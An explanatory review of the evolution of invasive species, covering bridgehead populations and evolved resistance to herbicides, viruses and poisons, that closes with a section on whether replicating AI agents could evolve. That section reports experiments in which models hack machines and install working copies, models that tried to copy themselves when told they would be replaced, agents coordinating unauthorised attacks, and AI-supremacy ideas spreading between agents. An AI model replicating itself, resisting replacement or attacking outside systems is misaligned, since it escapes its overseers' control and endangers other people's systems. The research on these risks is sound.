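Shuffling a wild population would usually be impossible, so field biologists need other ways to distinguish sorting from other explanations. *The evolutionary dynamics of biological invasions*, a 2021 review, recommends comparing populations from a single spread, which share a genetic background, and placing them along the gradient of declining genetic diversity left by repeated founding. This avoids mistaking a mixture of separate introductions for evolution at the front, but it cannot show how fast the species would have spread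 without evolving.

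## The bridgehead effect: invasive populations that seed later invasions

People also carry invasive species across oceans, far ahead of any front, and many of these journeys start outside the native range. An introduced population that becomes the source of further invasions is called a bridgehead population. The cane toads of Hawai'i are one example, since Australia's cane toads descend from them. Lombaert, Guillemaud and colleagues (2010), in *Bridgehead Effect in the Worldwide Invasion of the Biocontrol Harlequin Ladybird*, named the effect after the foothold an army gains on the far side of a bridge before it advances.

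Biologists have made two claims about bridgeheads. The first is that many invasions start from an earlier invasive population rather than from the native range. The second is that the bridgehead population seeded other invasions because it had evolved to be better at invading. The first can be true without the second. For example, people deliberately took toads from Hawai'i to Queensland, so that route needs no evolutionary explanation.

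### How geneticists reconstruct a route

Dates of first sightings give the order of invasions but not their sources. Matching an invader to the population with the most similar DNA can misidentify its source if it came from two populations. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 50% in the native range, but drift has changed it to 70% in one introduced population and 30% in another. An equal mixture of the two introduced populations has a frequency of 50%, so it looks as if it came straight from the native range.

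Approximate Bayesian computation avoids this error by simulating whole histories:

1. Researchers list the possible histories, such as "from Asia", "from North America" or "from a mixture of both".
2. A computer simulates each history many times, with different numbers of founders and different rates of mixing and mutation.
3. The researchers describe the real data and every simulated data set with the same statistics, such as the number of variants per gene and the genetic distance between populations.
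4. They keep the simulations that most resemble the real data and estimate from them how probable each history is.

If the computer simulated every history equally often and 900 of the 1,000 closest simulations came from one history, that history has a probability of roughly 90%. In practice, researchers refine the estimate with a regression.

The number of histories grows quickly with the number of possible sources. If a population came from one source or a mixture of two, n possible sources give n + n(n − 1)/2 histories, which is six for three sources and 21 for six. Researchers therefore work through the invaded regions in order of first sighting and settle the origin of each before moving to the next, so an early mistake can affect later answers. The method also cannot find a history that researchers left off the list.

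### The harlequin ladybird

The harlequin ladybird is an Asian beetle that eats aphids. People released it to control pests in North America from 1916, in Europe from 1982 and in South America from 1986, and for decades it failed to establish. Then wild populations appeared in Louisiana in 1988, Oregon in 1991, Belgium and Argentina in 2001, and South Africa by 2004.

Lombaert and colleagues compared the beetles at 18 DNA markers and ran between half a million and a million simulations of each possible invasion history. The two North American outbreaks came separately from the native range. Beetles from the eastern outbreak then invaded South America, Africa and Europe. In Europe, they interbred with a strain bred for pest control, which contributed an estimated 43% of the European beetles' ancestry (95% interval 18–83%). Simple measures of genetic distance had pointed to Asia as the source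 of the European beetles, as expected for a mixture of this kind.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with known histories. It missed their chosen history 3–16% of the time when that history was true, depending on the region, and wrongly picked it 0.6–8% of the time on average when another history was true. They also examined 200 live ladybirds that had arrived in Norway in 2007 on North American timber. These differed genetically from every population in the study except the eastern North American one.

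A larger analysis supported the main result but revised the inferred route. Lombaert, Guillemaud and colleagues (2014), in *Complementarity of statistical treatments to reconstruct worldwide routes of invasion*, used 1,442 beetles from 47 sites and found two bridgeheads in North America, which supplied at least six introductions to other continents. They warned that the choice of sites could change the results. It is well established that ladybirds from North America seeded other invasions, but the exact number of introductions is less certain.

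### Did the ladybird evolve in its bridgehead?

In 2010 Lombaert and colleagues also argued that the eastern North American beetles had become invasive through evolution. They noted that releases from Asia had failed for decades, and that the western population had spread more slowly and had seeded no other continent. They also reasoned that a single evolutionary change in the bridgehead population would explain several invasions more simply than a separate change in each new population.

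The second reason looks weaker since the 2014 analysis, because the other bridgehead is presumably the western population. Bertelsmeier and Keller dispute the other two reasons in *Bridgehead effects and role of adaptive evolution in invasive populations*. Most introductions fail whatever their source, so a run of failures does not show that native beetles were poor invaders, and two introductions from Asia did eventually succeed, in Louisiana and Oregon. One evolutionary change is the simplest explanation only if an invader has to change at all, since an explanation with no change would be simpler.

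There is good evidence that invasive ladybirds have changed, though. In *How do invasion syndromes evolve?*, Foucaud, Hufbauer and colleagues (2021) list several ways they differ from native beetles and report an attempt to reproduce these differences. They collected beetles in north-eastern China and bred some lines from the heaviest quarter of females in each generation and others from the females that reproduced earliest. They then compared both with unselected lines when food was plentiful.

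| Trait | Wild invasive beetles, compared with native ones | Lines bred for heavy females | Lines bred for early reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval development | Faster | No change | Faster |
| Female body mass | Heavier | Heavier | Heavier |
| Age at first reproduction | Earlier | No change | Earlier |
| Number of offspring | Higher | No change | Lower |
| Adult survival | Longer | No change | Shorter |

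Neither kind of selection produced the whole set of traits. Females bred to reproduce early had fewer offspring and shorter lives, while wild invasive females reproduce earlier, have more offspring and live longer. Foucaud and colleagues conclude that selection probably acted on several traits directly.

This is weak support for the idea of one decisive change in the bridgehead. Invasive populations from distinct sources show the same differences, which fits repeated evolution at least as well as a single change that spread from there. It is also unclear whether heavier or earlier-breeding females are more likely to found a population. The most relevant difference may be that invasive ladybirds suffer almost none of the harm from inbreeding that native ones do, probably because of purging. This would immediately help a few stowaways on a ship, which have to breed with relatives, but nobody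 has shown that it made the North American beetles better colonists.

### Ants at the border

Border inspections give a broader measure of how often invaders travel from places they had already invaded. *Recurrent bridgehead effects accelerate global alien ant spread* (Bertelsmeier, Ollier and colleagues, 2018) analysed 4,533 cases in which inspectors found foreign ants in cargo, mail or baggage, including only species that already had outdoor populations outside their native range.

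| | United States, 1914–1984 | New Zealand, 1955–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ants intercepted | 1,428 times | 3,105 times |
| Species | 51 | 45 |
| Came from outside the species' native range | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| Same figure for species classed as invasive | 88.4% | 95.2% |
| Same figure for other introduced species | 43.2% | 73.6% |
| Main source region | Latin America | Oceania |

These figures strongly support the claim about routes but provide little evidence about evolution. If every country exported equally many ants, a species native to ten countries and introduced in 30 others would have 75% of its interceptions come from outside its native range. Invasive species tend to be more widespread, which could also explain their higher percentages. The main source regions differed because the two countries trade with different neighbours, as Bertelsmeier and colleagues had predicted from transport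 alone.

They also found signs of a feedback loop. Species that a country's inspectors intercepted more often were more likely to have established there, and species established on more continents were intercepted more often. The first link was only just significant in the United States (P = 0.047). Traits such as nesting in cargo and tolerating many habitats might also make a species both often intercepted and widely established, without one causing the other.

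This kind of loop can speed up invasions without any evolution. Suppose each occupied region seeds one new region every 50 years on average. If only the native region exports the species, there will be two invasions after one century and four after two. If every newly invaded region also exports it at the same rate, there will be about six after one century and more than 50 after two.

In *The role of climatic similarity and bridgehead effects*, Mwebaze, Liebhold and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in records of 36 widespread ant species from 1827 to 2012. Imports from places with a similar climate helped predict where a species would establish, and the predictions improved substantially when the model included regions the ants had already invaded. Maps that show every introduction coming from the native range therefore misrepresent how species move, as Bertelsmeier and Ollier (2021)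 argue in *Bridgehead effects distort global flows of alien species*.

Genetic studies of single species support this. According to *Bridgehead effect and multiple introductions shape the global invasion history*, a destructive Asian termite probably reached the US mainland from Hawai'i, and the red imported fire ant, a South American species, spread to the rest of the world from the south-eastern United States.

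### More travellers or better invaders

An introduced population may seed more invasions simply because more of its members travel. Invaders often become far more abundant than they are at home, where they have more enemies and competitors. Transport networks also have a few hubs with many connections, and a species that reaches a hub can spread almost anywhere. Bertelsmeier and Keller argue that biologists should treat abundance and transport as the null hypothesis, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out.

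Suppose ladybirds from Asia and from eastern North America are equally likely to found a population on arrival, but 90% of the shipments carrying them come from North America. The chance that three new invasions all trace back to North America is then 0.9³, or 73%. Even if each source sent half of the shipments, the chance would be 12.5%.

A bridgehead population can also differ from most native ones without having evolved after its introduction. Little fire ants mostly live in the tropics, but some introduced populations live in colder places. Bertelsmeier and Keller cite a genetic study that traced these populations to the edge of the native range, where the ants were already suited to a Mediterranean climate. Hufbauer, Facon and colleagues propose that some species adapt to farms and towns in their native range, which makes them common near roads and ports. In that case, the evolution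 that helps the invasion happens before anyone moves the species.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to:

1. identify the native population from which the bridgehead came
2. raise offspring from both in a common garden, to show that they differ genetically
3. compare their survival and reproduction in each other's environments, ideally over several generations
4. release equal numbers from both in places that neither has occupied, and count how many populations establish.

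If the bridgehead population evolved to invade better, it should establish more often than other populations when equal numbers are released, whereas if it only exports more individuals, the success rates should be the same. Both effects could operate together, and the experiment would then show how much each contributes to the bridgehead's success.

Bertelsmeier and Keller's review of studies up to July 2017 found that no one had completed this sequence for any species. Genome scans cover only part of it. In glossy buckthorn, a shrub, researchers had found high diversity and signs of selection in a bridgehead population, but they had not shown that its plants differed in form or colonised better.

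The release step is the hardest, because it risks starting the invasions that researchers want to prevent. It would also require many releases. If 5% of native releases and 10% of bridgehead releases succeeded, an experiment would need about 430 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bertelsmeier and Keller suggest using records of past pest-control releases instead, because these include failures and sometimes the number of animals released. An analysis of these records would have to account for differences in the number released, and for laboratory breeding, which may have weakened some of the animals.

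Border agencies can watch bridgeheads more closely before researchers know whether these populations have evolved. Bertelsmeier and Keller agree with Lombaert and colleagues that bridgeheads deserve extra vigilance, because they send out more colonists either way.

### Two deer introductions from one bridgehead

When a bridgehead population has seeded two places at once, researchers can also test whether evolution repeats itself. In *Two Secondary Introductions From a Shared Bridgehead Population* (July 2026), Nugroho, Comte and colleagues studied rusa deer, which are native to Java and Bali. Twelve deer founded the population of New Caledonia in 1870. In 1907 a single ship took seven of their descendants to Illawarra, on Australia's east coast, and eight to Te Urewera in New Zealand. Both places are cooler and more seasonal than New Caledonia, and the deer have lived there for roughly 20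 generations.

The researchers compared 5,298 variable DNA positions in 104 deer from the bridgehead population in New Caledonia, 167 from Illawarra and 29 from Te Urewera in New Zealand. Heterozygosity was 0.364 in New Caledonia, 0.255 in Illawarra (30% lower) and 0.296 in Te Urewera (19% lower). Founding by seven or eight animals should remove only 6–7%, so both herds probably stayed small for several generations or had few breeding males. The Illawarra deer had also diverged much further from the New Caledonian deer, with an F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.20 compared with 0.06 for Te Urewera. F<sub>ST</sub> runs from 0 for populations with the same variant frequencies to 1 for populations with no variants in common.

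Nugroho and colleagues looked for positions in the genome that differed from New Caledonia more than shared history would predict. They found 47 in Illawarra and 83 in Te Urewera. Six were the same, which they interpret as parallel selection, meaning that both herds adapted through the same parts of the genome. Five of the six lie in or near known genes, whose functions include DNA repair, folate uptake, and bone formation. The other 41 and 77 positions were found in only one herd, as would be expected if selection had differed between the two.

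The overlap is larger than the 0.7 expected by chance if the two comparisons were independent (47 × 83 / 5,298). But both use the same New Caledonian deer as the baseline, so they are not fully independent. A variant that became rarer in New Caledonia after 1907 would seem to have become more common in both new herds. The two groups of founders also travelled together, and they may have shared unusual variants from the start if hunters caught them in the same place. The test measures the size of frequency differences, not their direction, so it does not show by itself that the same variant rose in both places.

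The evidence for divergent selection is weaker. The researchers set their cut-off at the most extreme 1% of values in data simulated without selection, so about 53 of the 5,298 positions should pass it by chance. If they used the same cut-off for each pair of populations, Illawarra's 47 positions are no more than expected by chance, and Te Urewera's 83 are only modestly more.

The links to environment have a similar weakness. In a scan of all three populations together, 96 positions in the genome stood out. Of these, 30 also matched differences in how much temperature varies through the year, and 32 matched differences in plant cover. But with only three populations, almost anything that sets one place apart will match the same positions, and most of the nearby genes appear on both the temperature and plant cover lists.

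Nugroho and colleagues acknowledge that genome scans produce many false positives, but they think the six shared positions are probably not among them. They also say that people may have illegally moved other rusa deer into Illawarra, where a few of the deer are hybrids with sambar, another species. The New Zealand sample is small. Nobody compared the deer's growth, cold tolerance or survival, so it is unknown whether any of the variants helps them.

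The study also did not test whether New Caledonia's deer had become better invaders before 1907, because it included no deer from Java or Bali. Deer on those islands are protected and hard to find, so Nugroho and colleagues suggest taking DNA from museum specimens. That DNA could show which variants changed in New Caledonia and whether the changes seen in both later herds began there.

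## Evolved resistance to control measures

Resistance is an inherited ability to survive a control measure. Any poison, virus or trap kills some individuals and spares others. If inherited differences affect which ones survive, control acts as natural selection, and the next generation is harder to kill. Museum specimens have shown which genetic variants changed in frequency in introduced European rabbits after people released a lethal virus to control them.

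### How fast resistance takes over

Suppose one in 10,000 plants of a clonal weed is resistant to a herbicide. Each treatment kills 90% of the susceptible plants and none of the resistant ones, and both kinds regrow equally fast between treatments.

| Treatment | Resistant share before | Share of all plants killed | Resistant share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
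| 3 | 1% | 89% | 9% |
| 4 | 9% | 82% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 45% | 91% |

A manager would notice little until the fifth treatment, when half the plants are already resistant. The ratio of resistant to susceptible plants changes each time by the factor

(1 − c) / s

where s is the share of susceptible plants that survive and c is the cost of resistance, the share of regrowth that resistant plants lose. Without a cost, the factor is 1/0.1, or 10. A cost of 20% lowers it to 8, which delays the halfway point only from the fourth treatment to the fifth. If treatment then stops, the same cost takes about 21 rounds of regrowth to bring resistance down from 50% to 1%.

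An untreated refuge has a larger effect. If a fifth of the weed escapes each treatment and the plants mix afterwards, s rises to 0.28 and the factor falls to 2.9, so resistance reaches 50% at the ninth treatment. Resistance declines only if the treatment kills a smaller share of the susceptible plants than the fitness cost removes from the resistant ones. With a 20% fitness cost, that would require a refuge covering about 78% of the weed, and the herbicide would then barely control it.

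### Hydrilla in Florida's lakes

The water weed hydrilla reached Florida in the early 1950s. The introduced plants were all female, so they spread only by fragments and buds. Managers treated whole lakes with fluridone, a herbicide that blocks an enzyme plants need to make carotenoids, the pigments that protect chlorophyll from strong light. Treated plants turn white and die.

Michel, Arias and colleagues (2004), in *Somatic mutation-mediated evolution of herbicide resistance in the nonindigenous invasive plant hydrilla*, tested plants from 200 Florida water bodies. Plants from 20 of them were resistant to the herbicide fluridone, and it took two to six times as much to stop their growth. The researchers found three different mutations, all in the same three-letter stretch of the gene for the enzyme that fluridone targets. Reversing the change at that position made the enzyme sensitive again,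 which is strong evidence that the mutations cause the resistance.

These were somatic mutations, which arise in a plant's body rather than in its seed or pollen. They usually die with the plant, but a piece of hydrilla with a single node can grow into a new one. Hydrilla has hundreds of millions of growing tips per hectare, and fluridone has to stay in the water for weeks, so even a very rare mutation is likely to occur somewhere in a treated lake. Michel and colleagues estimated that a resistant type could dominate a lake within two to three years.

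They suggested that resistance did not reduce the plants' fitness, because the altered enzymes worked about as fast as the normal one in test tubes. One was a third slower, though, and enzyme speed is only a rough guide to how well a plant grows. Field evidence comes from the Kissimmee Chain of Lakes, where large-scale fluridone treatment began in 1993 and resistant plants dominated by 2000. The last large treatments were in 2004. Netherland and Jones (2015), in *Fluridone-Resistant Hydrilla (Hydrilla verticillata) Is Still Dominant in the Kissimmee Chain*, sampled 260 sites in 2012 and found resistant plants at 80–90% of them.

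Resistance may still slow the plants' growth. If resistant plants made up 99% of the hydrilla in 2004 and grew 20% less each year than susceptible plants, they would still have made up 94% in 2012. But eight years without treatment did not make fluridone useful again there. Elsewhere in Florida, managers still use it on lakes where a genetic test shows susceptible plants.

Such a test can detect changes only in the gene it was designed for. In Eurasian watermilfoil, another invasive water weed, *Trait Mapping Utilizing a Newly Constructed Genome for Allohexaploid Invasive Eurasian Watermilfoil* found no link between fluridone resistance and the gene that had changed in hydrilla.

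### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

The myxoma virus causes a mild skin disease in its American hosts, but the strain Australia released in 1950 killed about 99.8% of infected European rabbits. Milder strains soon replaced it. Most still killed 70–95% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, so mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because rabbits' immune systems could control them (*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*).

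The rabbits evolved at the same time. Researchers measured this by catching wild rabbits and infecting them with standard strains. In 1961, the original strain killed only 71% of rabbits from one site in Victoria. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) puts 37 such trials on one scale and estimates that resistance rose by 2.37 standard deviations in the first ten years. At one generation a year, that is several times faster than most changes in *Polygonum cespitosum*. The scale is less certain because researchers had to use deadlier strains as resistance rose, but rabbit numbers recovered when resistance increased, as expected.

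Resistance then stayed level for 10–15 years, probably because food had become scarce. At one site, a fifth of the young rabbits survived the disease but died soon afterwards, apparently of hunger, so resistance gained them little. European rabbit fleas, which Australians had introduced to carry the virus, were widespread by 1975, and resistance then rose again. At a site too dry for the fleas, rabbits still had low resistance in the late 1980s.

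In Britain, where the fleas were already present, resistance rose more slowly, perhaps because the disease killed more rabbits. Suppose 10% of rabbits never catch the virus. If it kills 99% of the rest, 92% of the surviving breeders are rabbits that were never infected, and these are no more resistant than average. If it kills 80% of the rest, uninfected rabbits are only 36% of the surviving breeders. If the most resistant infected rabbits are the ones that survive, selection is about four times as strong at the 80% death rate.

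Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel adaptation of rabbit populations to myxoma virus*, compared the genes of modern rabbits with those of museum specimens from Australia, France and Britain. Many of the same variants had become more common in all three countries. Between 84% and 93% of the variants under selection, depending on the test, were already present in the old specimens. Many were in immune genes, including one for interferon, a protein that helps cells resist viruses. The interferon variant at first became about 16% more common each year relative to its alternative, but it has since become less favourable, which suggests that it also has a disadvantage.

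When Cooke and colleagues published in 2023, nobody had measured rabbits' resistance to myxoma virus for almost 30 years. Australian strains of the virus collected in 2012–2015 could still kill laboratory rabbits quickly. Australia added a second virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, in the 1990s. A new type of that virus arrived in 2015 without official release and cut rabbit numbers by 60% on average. *Epidemiological characterization and risk assessment of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus 2* predicts that rabbit numbers will recover from that as well. *First Detection of Benign Rabbit Caliciviruses in Chile* cites an estimate that biological control of rabbits was worth more than A$70 billion to Australia between 1950 and 2011, so control can pay even when its target evolves.

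### Rats and anticoagulants

Warfarin and similar poisons block an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, so poisoned rodents bleed to death. Changes in the enzyme's gene, *Vkorc1*, can stop the poison from binding. Resistance appeared in Britain by the end of the 1950s, within a decade of warfarin's introduction, and in the United States in the 1970s. Manufacturers then introduced stronger anticoagulants, which overcame only some of the resistance.

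One resistance variant made up 21% of the *Vkorc1* copies in French rats in a survey published in 2010, and more than 60% in 2014–2015, according to *Adaptative evolution of the Vkorc1 gene in Mus musculus domesticus*. The second figure comes from unpublished data on 180 rats. The two surveys covered different sites, so part of the rise may be due to where people set traps.

Rats elsewhere may have little resistance of this kind. Yu, Toledo and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats*, found a change to the enzyme in only 2% of 143 rats from the north-eastern United States, and its effect is unknown. In house mice from the same region, 84% had at least one change, and at least 69% had one known to confer resistance. Pest controllers supplied many of the samples from carcasses, so the survey may underestimate resistance if poison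 killed those animals. It would also miss rats that resist by breaking the poison down faster.

### *Aedes* mosquitoes and pyrethroids

*Aedes aegypti*, which spreads dengue and yellow fever, reached the Americas from Africa on slave ships from the 1500s onwards. Health agencies spray it mainly with pyrethroids, which bind to the sodium channels that nerve cells use to send signals. Mutations called *kdr*, for "knockdown resistance", alter the channel so that the insecticide binds poorly. Reports of insects resisting DDT and natural pyrethrins date from the 1950s. Since then, *kdr* mutations have become more common in Latin America, South-East Asia and Africa, often where spraying is heaviest.

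One of these mutations arose independently more than once (*Evolution of kdr haplotypes in worldwide populations of Aedes aegypti*). Many mosquitoes carry several of the mutations along with enzymes that break down the insecticide. Such combinations can raise resistance dramatically (*Global distribution and impact of knockdown resistance mutations in Aedes aegypti*). A related invader, *Aedes albopictus*, has colonised every continent except Antarctica in about 50 years, and reports of resistance in it are also emerging (Tancredi, Papandrea and colleagues, 2020, *Tracing temporal and geographic distribution of resistance to pyrethroids*).

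### Resistance that arrives, resistance that arises, and learning

*Aedes aegypti* invaded Iran only recently but already carries several *kdr* (knockdown resistance) mutations at fairly high frequencies. *Kdr genotyping and the first report of V410L and V1016I kdr mutations* found two that are common in the Americas but that nobody had reported from Asia. The mosquitoes probably came from an American population in which insecticide spraying had already selected for these mutations. The same mutations could have arisen again in Iran, but it is less likely that both would do so at once.

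Hydrilla is the opposite case, because the three mutations became common only after managers began using fluridone in Florida. Rabbits fall between the two, because they brought their resistance variants to Australia, but the virus made those variants common only after 1950. Resistance in American rodents probably has both origins, since Yu and colleagues cite a survey that attributed it to repeated mutation and to gene flow from Europe. A few house mice also carry a resistant *Vkorc1* that came from hybridization with another mouse species.

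If resistance arrived with the invader, managers need a different poison from the first day, and border inspections can keep out worse strains. If it arose locally, less frequent treatment might have delayed it.

Animals can also survive control by learning. Rats are wary of new objects, and a rat that falls ill soon after eating a bait may refuse it afterwards. *VKORC1 sequence variants associated with resistance to anticoagulant rodenticides in Irish populations* explains that anticoagulants work well against rats partly because they take days or weeks to kill. A rat therefore has little chance to connect the illness with the bait. Researchers can separate learning from evolution by raising the young of survivors without contact with the bait or with older rats. If the young accept the bait as readily as other rats do, the survivors had learned to avoid it. If the young still avoid it,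 the wariness is probably inherited, and control may have selected for it.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that an animal passes to more than half of its offspring. In the most studied kind, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at a chosen sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it usually copies the drive into the gap. If copying succeeds 90% of the time, an animal with one copy passes the drive to 95% of its young. At that rate, a drive that starts at 1% of gene copies and does no harm would exceed 50% in seven generations. Drives can therefore spread a trait that harms the species, such as female infertility.

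Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends and leaves a changed sequence that the enzyme no longer recognises. If the gene still works, carriers of the changed sequence are healthy and immune to the drive, and selection favours them strongly when the drive causes infertility. Wild populations may already contain such variants.

Designers try to prevent this in three ways:

- They target a sequence so essential that almost any change to it kills or sterilises the carrier.
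- They make the drive cut at several places in the same gene. If one cut in 10,000 produces a working resistant copy and a population undergoes a million cuts per generation, about 100 such copies arise each generation. If resistance needs two independent changes, one arises about every 100 generations.
- They put a working copy of an essential gene inside the drive and make the drive destroy the natural copies, so that animals left with only damaged copies die.

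In laboratory cages, a gene drive aimed at a highly conserved part of a sex-determining gene spread through populations of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* and eliminated them. Wild populations are far larger, so resistance has far more chances to arise. Gene drives also need sexual reproduction between different individuals, so they would not work against Florida's hydrilla and would spread slowly in species that usually fertilise themselves.

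### Choosing how to treat

A high dose with a refuge works best in sexual species. Suppose a resistance variant makes up 1% of gene copies. About one animal in 50 has a single copy, but only one in 10,000 has two. If the dose is high enough to kill animals with one copy, almost nothing survives in the treated area. The few survivors mostly mate with susceptible animals from the refuge, and the next treatment kills their one-copy offspring. Similarly, British rabbits that avoided infection diluted the resistance of those that survived it.

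This strategy would fail against hydrilla because the weed does not mate and a single resistant copy of the gene protected every resistant plant that Michel and colleagues tested. Higher doses would also kill native plants. The Aquatic Plant Management Society's *Herbicide Resistance Stewardship in Aquatic Plant Management* notes that the maximum permitted dose can be 30 times the lowest effective one, and that spot treatments drift and expose plants outside the target area to weak doses.

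Combining two poisons with different targets makes resistance much rarer. If one plant in 10,000 resists each poison, only one in 100 million resists both. Hydrilla grows so densely that this could still mean one or more resistant plants per hectare. Combinations also fail if one mechanism, such as a detoxifying enzyme, defeats both poisons, or if resistance to one is already common.

Rotation helps mainly when resistance reduces fitness. In the weed example with a 20% fitness penalty, alternating the herbicide with an equally effective one means that resistance reaches 50% after about ten treatments instead of five. The first herbicide is still used only five times, so rotation makes it last for more years but hardly any more uses. The University of Florida advises testing hydrilla genetically before using fluridone, then rotating or combining fluridone with other herbicides (UF/IFAS's *Fluridone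 considerations*). However, lake managers often have few affordable alternatives, and low-level resistance to another herbicide, endothall, has appeared in two Florida lakes.

Removing every individual quickly is the surest way to prevent resistance, because small populations rarely contain a resistant individual. If one in 10,000 is resistant, a group of 100 has a 1% chance of including one, while a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Acting in time is difficult. Underwater weeds are hard to see until they are widespread, and the Aquatic Plant Management Society says that people often oppose herbicides until the problem is large. Traps and sealed entry points can still help against rodents that are resistant to a poison.

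### When partial control is worse than none

Partial control can leave as many pests as before and make them harder to kill. Suppose an annual spray kills 60% of susceptible mosquitoes, and the survivors' offspring restore the population before the next spray. If one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant at the start, and resistance doesn't otherwise affect survival or reproduction, about half will be resistant after ten years. Each spray will have reduced the population only briefly, and in a dengue outbreak, an emergency spray that would once have killed 90% of the mosquitoes will kill about 45%.

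Partial control is worth that loss when the reduction itself is valuable, as it was for Australia's rabbits, or when another effective method is available. It is worse than no control when the population recovers quickly, damage barely decreases, and managers will need the same product later to stop an outbreak or eradicate a new population.

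## What selection at an expanding front suggests about replicating AI agents

Florida's lake managers did not want herbicide-resistant hydrilla, but their treatments selected for it. Some researchers argue that software could evolve in a similarly unplanned way. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer. A replicating AI agent can start further working copies of itself, or of a modified version, on other computers. The argument that such agents would evolve to spread better has four premises:

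1. Agents can start working copies of themselves.
2. The copies differ, and their own copies inherit the differences.
3. Some of the differences affect how well a copy spreads.
4. There are still suitable computers that no copy occupies.

If all four hold, better spreaders become more common without anyone intending it. Evolution needs only the first three, since copies that had filled every suitable computer would still compete to replace one another, as animals in a range core do. The fourth premise makes the population resemble an invasion front, where reaching new places matters more than keeping old ones.

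The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early version of the case in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry summarises it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* as a claim that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich disputed that claim but agreed that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, then argued in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that AI systems may soon become capable of Darwinian evolution and that debates about AI risk have underrated this possibility.

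### Starting working copies

A working copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), the software that runs them, and a computer powerful enough for both. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a computer and set up a working copy there. Within about a year, success rose from almost none to a substantial share of attempts in one family of models, and to most attempts in another. Some copies then made further copies on other machines without human help.

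The tests were much easier than the open internet. The researchers built the target computers with a simple weakness and no defences, and told the agents which computer to attack. The most successful agents installed a different model that anyone can download, because their own weights were out of reach on company servers. They could pass on their instructions to that model, but not their abilities. Models that copied their own weights succeeded in a minority of attempts, and one of them did worse at later steps in a chain, although the targets also changed from step to step.

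The experiment measured whether agents can replicate when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In other experiments, some models tried to copy themselves after researchers told them they would be replaced. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite an earlier experiment as an example of self-replication without explicit prompting, but Air and colleagues note that the agent in that experiment already had access to the target machine. So the first premise holds in the laboratory, but nobody has shown that it holds outside.

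A population of agents can also grow without copying, by recruiting agents that are already running. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count these recruits as new members. Their example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a message board to share discoveries and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. A recruited agent keeps its own model, so it inherits at most a message from its recruiters.

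### What a copy inherits

Computers normally copy files exactly, so a lineage of copied weights would vary even less than a clone of Japanese knotweed, which gains mutations as it grows. Differences would have to come from what surrounds the weights, such as instructions, memory files, tools and settings. In the replication tests, agents did configure their copies differently, but the experiment did not test whether such differences persist in later copies or affect their spread.

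The evidence is better for variation in text that passes between agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one set of experiments, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers instructed one of them to spread an ideology. Some were mostly harmless, such as a deep love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

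The ideas spread, but harmful ones spread less readily than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread in three of the six models tested. Ideas spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them on to the rest. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely resistant to the ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited.

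These texts meet the second premise more clearly than whole agents do. They include instructions for each new host to copy them onward, which favours exact copying, but the hosts also adapted what they received. In one run, agents turned the whale theme into a joint "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memories. The evidence for the first two premises therefore comes from separate experiments, because the work on copying whole agents did not cover inherited differences and the work on inherited text did not involve new agents.

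Exact copying should slow evolution by limiting variation, but deliberate changes could speed it up. An agent that can edit its own instructions, or train a successor, does not have to wait for a beneficial copying error. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in its announcement of the Müller paper that evolvable AI could also inherit acquired traits, which animals generally cannot. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian inheritance and models how it changes the speed of adaptation.

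Suppose each agent starts with a 6% chance of success per attempt and raises it by 0.2 percentage points through experience. If its copies begin with the original settings, every generation starts at 6%. If they inherit what their parent learned, the fifteenth generation of copies starts at 9% through learning alone, and selection can raise the rate further. But copies would also inherit mistakes, so an agent that misjudged a change to itself would pass the fault to all its descendants.

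### Who decides which versions spread

The third premise is easy to support in a narrow sense. Models differ in how often they succeed at replication, and texts differ in how well they spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found their most infectious texts by having a model rewrite a pool of candidates over successive generations and scoring each one on its spread, which could only work because some versions spread better than others. But the researchers chose the score, so the experiment was closer to plant breeding than to an invasion.

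Müller and colleagues call this the breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. Almost all AI development today fits the breeder scenario. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will, at least initially, decide which systems receive computing resources, and so which lineages grow. Boudry does not consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves, a step towards wild evolution, because its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce offspring.

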